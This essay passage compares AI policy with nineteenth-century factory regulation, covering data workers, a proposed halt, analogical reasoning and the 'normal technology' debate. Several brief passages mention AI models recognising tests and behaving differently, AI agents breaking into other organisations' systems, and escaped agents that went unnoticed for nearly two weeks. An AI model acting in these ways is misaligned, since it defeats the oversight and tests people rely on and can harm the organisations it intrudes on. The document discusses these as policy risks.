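Defenders of badly paid data work argue that people accept it freely and would be worse off without it. Pope Leo XIII answered this defence in *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 letter on the rights and duties of capital and labour. He wrote that a worker who accepts harsh terms out of necessity, because no employer or contractor offers better ones, is the victim of force and injustice. He concluded that a wage must at least support a frugal worker, whatever the worker agreed to.

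Leo XIII asked states to protect people who could not protect themselves, especially from excessive hours and from starting factory work too young. He did not want to close the factories, and he rejected the socialist plan to abolish private property. He said employers should pay a just wage and allow time for rest and worship. He defended workers' right to form associations, and preferred to leave disputes about hours and pay to these associations or to special boards, with state support if necessary.

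Pope Leo XIV chose his name partly because of this history. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to AI, which raised new questions about human dignity, justice and labour. He signed his own letter on AI on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". This subject is broader than that of *Rerum Novarum*, and it suits a technology that affects people as citizens, patients and children as well as workers.

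Leo XIII's reasoning applies to data work with few changes. On his view, a signed contract would not excuse OpenAI or Meta if a contractor's workers had signed it because they had nothing better. But by the time he wrote, 58 years after Parliament created factory inspectors, states had already shown that they could enforce employers' duties to workers. Nobody has yet enforced them for work that a company in California buys through a contractor in Nairobi.

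### What would a halt do for workers?

A halt to new models would leave employers free to use the ones they have. The main exception would be a law that also banned existing models, as the Sanders and Casar bill might through its list of precursor traits. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with Accenture, found that AI can already automate or help with 41% of work tasks. Firms have been slow to adopt AI, and only about a third of their experiments with it succeed. Harvard Gazette reports that Fuller expects this to change as cheaper and more specialised AI agents arrive. Companies could build many of these agents by adapting existing models, so AI could still have much of its effect on jobs during a halt.

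The power loom is a useful comparison. If Parliament had banned improvements to it in 1820, mill owners could have kept buying existing models. They would probably have bought fewer looms than they did, since later ones were better, but the ban would not have raised weavers' pay.

A halt could make things worse for data workers. Companies that stopped training new models would need less labelling, and their contractors would presumably dismiss workers without compensation, as happened to many of the women whom Parliament removed from the mines in 1842. Moderators would keep their jobs, because people would still post violent videos, but their conditions would not improve.

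Labour law and union contracts can deal with such conditions. A law could set a minimum rate for labelling, limit the hours anyone spends on disturbing material, require independent counselling, and make the company that buys the labels liable for how its contractors treat workers. The last rule matters most because it would apply wherever the company sent the work. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for people who work through an app or website to claim the rights of employees, and forbids platforms to dismiss anyone by an automated decision alone. It covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect labellers in places like Nairobi.

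Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023 through bargaining, without any new law. After a 148-day strike, their new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The studios could still use the technology, but the writers gained a say in how it was used. Few data workers could afford to strike for that long, and their employers could replace them much more easily.

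Labour law protects people who have jobs, so it is less help to a graduate whom nobody has hired. Stricter rules on dismissal could even make firms more reluctant to take on beginners. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. These jobs would also strengthen workers' bargaining position, since people with several job offers can ask for better pay.

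The strongest argument for a halt on workers' behalf concerns AI that does not exist yet. In an 1821 letter that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that nobody would need to hire workers if machines could do everything workers did. Strikes would be useless, and laws on pay and hours would protect very few people. Employment figures so far do not show that this is about to happen, but as Elmendorf points out, they cannot rule it out either. Someone who expects it soon has a reason to want a halt even if the AI is perfectly safe. A temporary halt would only postpone the problem, though, and people would still need an income afterwards. A public fund that owned part of the AI companies, like the one Sanders has proposed, could provide one.

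## Does the history of factory regulation show that AI should be regulated and not halted?

The factory laws are good evidence that a government can reduce an industry's harms without closing it, provided that people survive those harms, can see what causes them, and can pass a better law when the first one fails. Most of the harms AI causes today meet these conditions, but those from an AI system that nobody could switch off would not, so the history of factory regulation is little help in deciding whether to build one.

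### What makes an argument from analogy strong?

People who argue from analogy start with a case they know, such as the cotton mills, and draw a conclusion about one they don't. Such an argument can be weak even when the two cases have many similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher. Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and sometimes have moons, as the Earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants too. His list left out liquid water, which matters far more to life than a moon does.

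The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a better test, which is to ask first what connected the shared features to the result in the familiar case, and then whether the new case lacks anything that this connection depends on.

Courts often reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. A lift is much more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts based their decisions on who could have discovered the danger.

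The Factory Acts worked, to the extent that they did, because inspectors could walk into a mill and see who was there, the harm mostly stopped when the practice stopped, owners controlled their machines and so could obey, and Parliament could correct its own mistakes. The analogy with AI is strong only if AI shares these features. People who compare AI with steam power usually point out that both raise productivity, replace skilled workers and frighten the public, which is true but doesn't explain why the Acts worked.

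### Testing the premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Early factories did grave harm.
2. Laws reduced the harm without stopping industry.
3. Stopping industry would have been worse.
4. AI is like the factories in the respects that made regulation the right choice.

The harms of factories were grave but limited, because no accident in a mill could have killed everyone in Lancashire, let alone everyone in the world.

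The claim that laws reduced the harm is true of working hours but less clearly true of child labour. It also omits bans on particular practices, such as slavery and the use of white phosphorus in matches. A ban only on superintelligence would be more like the ban on phosphorus matches than like closing the mills.

The ban on phosphorus matches gives only limited support for halting AI, because governments imposed it after doctors had been treating ruined jaws for decades. Superintelligence hasn't been built, so it has no victims yet. The closest precedent for banning a technology before it causes harm is the Austrian emperor's refusal to allow steam railways, which was meant to protect his own rule.

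Stopping industry for ever would almost certainly have been worse than regulating it. Around 1800 roughly a third of British children died before the age of five, and fewer than one in 100 do now. But few supporters of a halt want to end AI development for ever, and delaying industrialisation by ten years would have done far less harm than preventing it. If the delay had shifted the whole history of British wages back by ten years, real wages would have been about 2% lower in 1840 and about an eighth lower in 1900, on Allen's figures. Britain might also have lost ground to France.

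The first three premises make a sound argument against shutting down AI permanently, but they have little bearing on a moratorium or on a ban on one kind of AI that doesn't exist. The two sides' real disagreement is over the fourth premise.

### Where AI differs from the mills

| | Early factories | Frontier AI | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from mistakes | Parliament corrected its laws for 50 years | Possible for most harms, perhaps not for loss of control | Supporters of a halt |
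| Speed | 48 years from the first power loom patent to government inspectors | Under four years from ChatGPT to EU enforcement, but models improved much faster | Supporters of a halt or of pacing |
| Victims | Mostly workers, who could meet and protest | Potentially everyone | Neither side clearly |
| Number of firms | About 4,000 textile mills | A few developers at the frontier | Both sides, since any law is easier to enforce |
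| Behaviour of the machine | Did what its owner set it to do | Can act without instructions and may recognise a test | Supporters of a halt |

The most important difference between the two cases is how well society could recover from a failed law. The Acts of 1802 and 1819 were largely useless, and children lost years of their lives as a result, but Parliament was still able to pass the Act of 1833. Trial and error eventually made the factory laws work. If the first failure of an AI law could leave nobody able to correct it, the analogy lacks this essential element. But this applies only to AI capable of causing such a failure. Legislators can correct a bad law on chatbots or hiring software much as they corrected the early Factory Acts.

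The speed of regulation is harder to compare. Technology has always vexed politicians and regulators, as Jassem (2026) observes in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, but lawmakers have been quicker this time. Edmund Cartwright patented his power loom in 1785, and Parliament appointed its four inspectors in 1833, by which time machines were weaving more than half of Britain's cotton cloth. The European Commission could enforce rules on general AI models less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. But the power loom still did the same job in 1833, whereas in about the same four years AI went from writing passable essays to leading a quarter of Anthropic's research.

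*Radical Optionality* argues that governments built their regulatory institutions for slower change, and that waiting for certainty has its own risks. A halt would give legislators time to catch up, but they would have to write the law imposing it in a hurry. Hurried drafting can lead to loose wording, as in the Sanders and Casar bill's list of forbidden traits.

Mill workers lived near one another and had injuries to show, so they could protest in large numbers, although few of them could vote. Today nearly every adult in a democracy can vote, and legislators would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, which gives them a more personal interest than most MPs had in the mills. But it is hard to organise people around an injury that nobody has suffered yet. People outside the United States share the risk that American companies take but have no vote on American law. The enslaved people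 who grew Britain's cotton had no vote on British law either, were far worse off, and got nothing from the Factory Acts.

The small number of AI developers makes both regulation and a halt more practical. The four factory inspectors had about 1,000 mills each. Six companies signed the White House accord, so the same number of inspectors would have fewer than two companies each. But these companies are far richer than any mill owner and can hire the people who would otherwise inspect them. And once a company releases a model's weights, inspectors would again have thousands of operators to oversee.

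Finally, mill owners deceived inspectors by hiding children and falsifying certificates, but their machines could not deceive anyone. The best comparison from the period is the steam boiler, which could explode even though its owner didn't want it to. The pressure tests that Congress required worked because a boiler behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas an AI model that recognises a test might behave differently. Fines give its developer a reason to be careful, but even a careful developer can't control a model if no reliable method exists. Researchers may yet find tests that models can't fool, which would make this difference matter much less.

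### The best case that AI is like earlier technologies

*AI as Normal Technology* contains the fullest defence of the fourth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI's significance to that of electricity. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, objected that something on that scale still feels "pretty abnormal". Narayanan accepts the scale, but his claim is about speed and control.

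A new method changes the economy slowly, because companies must first turn it into products and people must reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. If AI spreads this slowly, governments have time to regulate each use as it arrives.

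Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument from competition. Companies in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation once raced to cut corners on safety, until regulators made them bear the costs of their carelessness. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

On loss of control, they think a dangerous system would fail long before anyone trusted it with power. For example, people would not give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings but the model cannot examine theirs.

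AI has not yet caused widespread unemployment, which fits this account fairly well. The evidence on safety fits it less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from deployment, not development, but the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were still in their developers' hands, so slow adoption did nothing to prevent the break-ins. The damage was small, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary defences such as better computer security. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, although it is one of the main reasons that governments race.

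They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. The distinction is helpful, but it doesn't obviously favour going ahead, because companies keep building more capable AI while researchers study the danger, whereas nobody was changing the asteroid's course while astronomers measured it.

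An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with OpenAI's October figures because those cover tasks that a researcher had already defined. The case studies suggest that recursive self-improvement without people is further off than the companies' figures might imply, but they cannot show how much further.

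### What counts as an extraordinary law?

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI posed abnormal dangers, some of which surprise even its developers. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

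They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

This is a sensible standard, and it gives mixed results for the proposals of 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill is precautionary, but its sponsors are using the normal process, since it can take effect only if Congress passes it. The June directive that restricted Anthropic's models was more extraordinary, because officials issued it without a new law. Who is responsible depends on the danger. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is mainly to blame, but if a model escapes and attacks the hospital without instructions, the developer is the obvious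 person to restrain.

Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover, instead of limiting who can build or use powerful models. When worms first spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and fixed it faster. The US government did try to restrict encryption in the 1990s because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on AI models might also fail quickly, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

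Resilience is valuable under almost any view of AI, and governments have neglected it. But it has the same limit as the Factory Acts, because a society must survive an attack to recover from it.

The critique *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to a more basic step, which is to infer that AI belongs with electricity and the internet because its effects may arrive gradually at first. The objection seems right, since a technology can start slowly and still end very differently. But the critique concludes that, because AI is not normal, Western countries must avoid slowing their defences while their adversaries advance, not that development should stop. Rejecting the comparison with the mills therefore removes one argument against a halt, but it isn't itself a reason to halt.

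Accepting the comparison also doesn't mean leaving AI unregulated. Parliament treated the mills as a normal industry and still sent inspectors into them. The legal review site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case is not an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### A legislator in 1800

Suppose a member of Parliament in 1800 learns from a trustworthy source that steam power has a one in ten chance of killing everyone on Earth. Everything else about the Industrial Revolution stays the same. Should Parliament regulate the factories or halt them?

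Limiting children's hours would still be a good idea, but it would not reduce the risk of extinction. About a billion people were alive in 1800, so a one in ten chance of extinction amounts to 100 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the population of Britain. In return, the people taking this risk would see real wages rise by only about 6% over 30 years, on Allen's figures.

If ten years of study could halve the risk, Parliament should clearly wait. People would give up a small rise in wages, and the delay would save, on average, the lives of five people in every hundred.

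If study could not reduce the risk at all, the choice would be between adopting steam now and never adopting it. Someone who cared only about people alive in 1800 would choose never, but someone who also cared about later generations might not. If the chance of extinction is 10% and extinction is worth nothing, adopting steam is better on average when an industrial future is more than about 11% better than a future without industry (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Most people today would say it is much better than that, though they might still deny that Parliament had any right to gamble with everyone's lives.

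If France was going to build equally dangerous steam engines anyway, Britain would have gained almost nothing by stopping alone. An effective halt would have required an agreement with Napoleon and inspections of French coal mines.

One could object that anyone can invent a one in ten chance of doom, and that a legislator who believed every such warning would never allow anything new. That is a good reason to ask where the number came from. For AI, some estimates come from people who build it, and those estimates could be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, but a legislator who sets them aside still has to decide what to do.

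The example keeps every familiar similarity between steam and AI but adds one fact about the risk, and that fact changes what Parliament should do. By Bartha's test, that fact is an essential difference, and no further evidence about wages or working hours can offset it.

### Can survivors judge the Industrial Revolution fairly?

Optimists often appeal to the whole history of technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary that the Cato Institute published in November, Schlott (2026) argues that history is a helpful guide and that technology makes lives better. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), Adam Thierer, who wrote a book in favour of innovation without prior permission, says that "technology has been a friend of humanity" and that AI will be too. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn't Panic About AI* adds that mechanised textile mills eventually employed far more people than the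 hand trades they replaced.

This claim is true of averages over two centuries, and people who expect AI to make most workers permanently poorer should take it seriously. But the people making the judgement are comfortable and mostly descended from those who survived the change. Most handloom weavers never saw the benefits, and the extra jobs in the mills went largely to other people.

The record is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to write the history of a technology that killed everyone. Suppose that nine inventions had each carried a one in ten chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all nine would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%, but any survivors would still count nine successes out of nine. Smaller disasters are better evidence, since people survive to record them. The worst steamboat explosion killed fewer than 2,000 people, which is a good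 reason to think that steam engines would never have caused extinction. Nuclear weapons have not caused extinction either, but there have been several frightening false alarms.

The choice of examples can make the record look better than it is. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine scares that proved largely unfounded, from writing and the printing press to the bicycle and video games. Most were about morals, memory or manners. A list that included asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide (a sedative that caused severe birth defects) would give a different impression, because the people who worried about them were right.

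### The harm that the factory inspectors missed

Climate change is the most serious counterexample to the claim that society regulated industry's harms in time. Mills and railways burned coal from the start. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius, somewhat higher than most modern estimates. Governments did not agree on a climate treaty until 1992, and more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990.

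Parliament could act on pollution when its effects were obvious. Factories that made soda, a chemical used in soap and glass, released an acid gas that stripped the leaves from nearby trees. The Alkali Act of 1863 required their owners to capture 95% of the gas, and inspectors checked that they did. Carbon dioxide was harder to act on because it has no smell, spreads around the world and does most of its damage to people born later. There was also no injured worker to complain about it or single factory to blame.

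Some of AI's risks have the same features as climate change, and the Factory Acts are no evidence that governments will deal with them in time. But climate change is a better argument for early regulation than for a halt. A ban on coal in 1800 would have kept billions of people poor. A modest carbon tax from the mid-twentieth century, along with more research on alternatives, would have prevented much of the damage and kept most of the benefits.

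Alex Epstein, a defender of fossil fuels, tells Townhall that opponents of AI repeat the mistakes of opponents of fossil fuels, who in his view deny the benefits and exaggerate the dangers. He is right that the benefits were enormous, but the comparison doesn't help his case much, because ignoring the dangers for so long is now harming the world.

Climate change also differs from loss of control in that it gets worse gradually, so governments that start late can still prevent some of the harm. They might not have that chance with an AI that had already escaped.

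### Different risks need different comparisons

No single precedent covers everything AI does. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses a different comparison for each part of the problem. It compares AI's catastrophic risks to those of nuclear technology, because some mistakes would be irreversible and affect the whole world. It compares AI's effects on work and the economy to those of the Industrial Revolution. It treats AI's market structure as a continuation of the history of personal computers, the internet and smartphones, in which a few companies controlled the technology while billions of people used it.

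This is more useful than arguing about whether AI is "really" like steam or the bomb. The comparison can also affect policy unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that beliefs about what kind of technology AI is often shape policymakers' priorities implicitly.

Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. The last column of the table gives the result of each test, based on the evidence available in December 2026.

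| Test | Sign of a break with the pattern | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends stop predicting performance | Partly; pretraining loss has fallen much faster than its earlier trend |
| Self-improvement | AI improves its own training without human oversight | Not fully; Claude leads some research, but under supervision |
| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Unclear; OpenAI stopped its escaped agents but took nearly two weeks to notice them |
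| Resources | Chips, energy and data stop limiting progress | No; frontier training still needs vast numbers of chips |
| Absorption | Change overwhelms labour markets, schools and law within months | Not for jobs so far; legislators are struggling |

Two years ago it would have been easy to answer no to all five questions. It is harder now, though the answers don't show that the pattern has ended.

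Makrehchi is too confident about the past. He argues that history contains no true singularities, because societies eventually absorbed every upheaval. His examples include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. Those diseases killed most of the people then living in the Americas. States and markets continued afterwards, but they mostly belonged to other people. If that counts as absorbing a shock, it is not very reassuring that societies have always done so.

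His comparisons can also support opposite conclusions about the same decision. In the history of computing, freely available software limited the power of large companies, so he recommends investing in open AI models. But he also notes that models spread easily once someone releases their weights, which is a serious danger if AI is comparable to nuclear technology. Narayanan and Kapoor face the same conflict and doubt that compromise can resolve it. Wide access to powerful models protects people against concentrated power if AI is a normal technology, but it could make an uncontrollable system impossible to recall if it isn't.

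How far the comparison with factories holds could reasonably depend on what a model can do. Makrehchi would govern most uses of AI with audits, standards and liability, and reserve capability thresholds, staged release and emergency shutdown for the extreme ones. Factory regulation is a good precedent for most of this. It offers much less guidance on where to set the thresholds, because a mill owner could tell roughly what a new loom would do before buying it, while AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.
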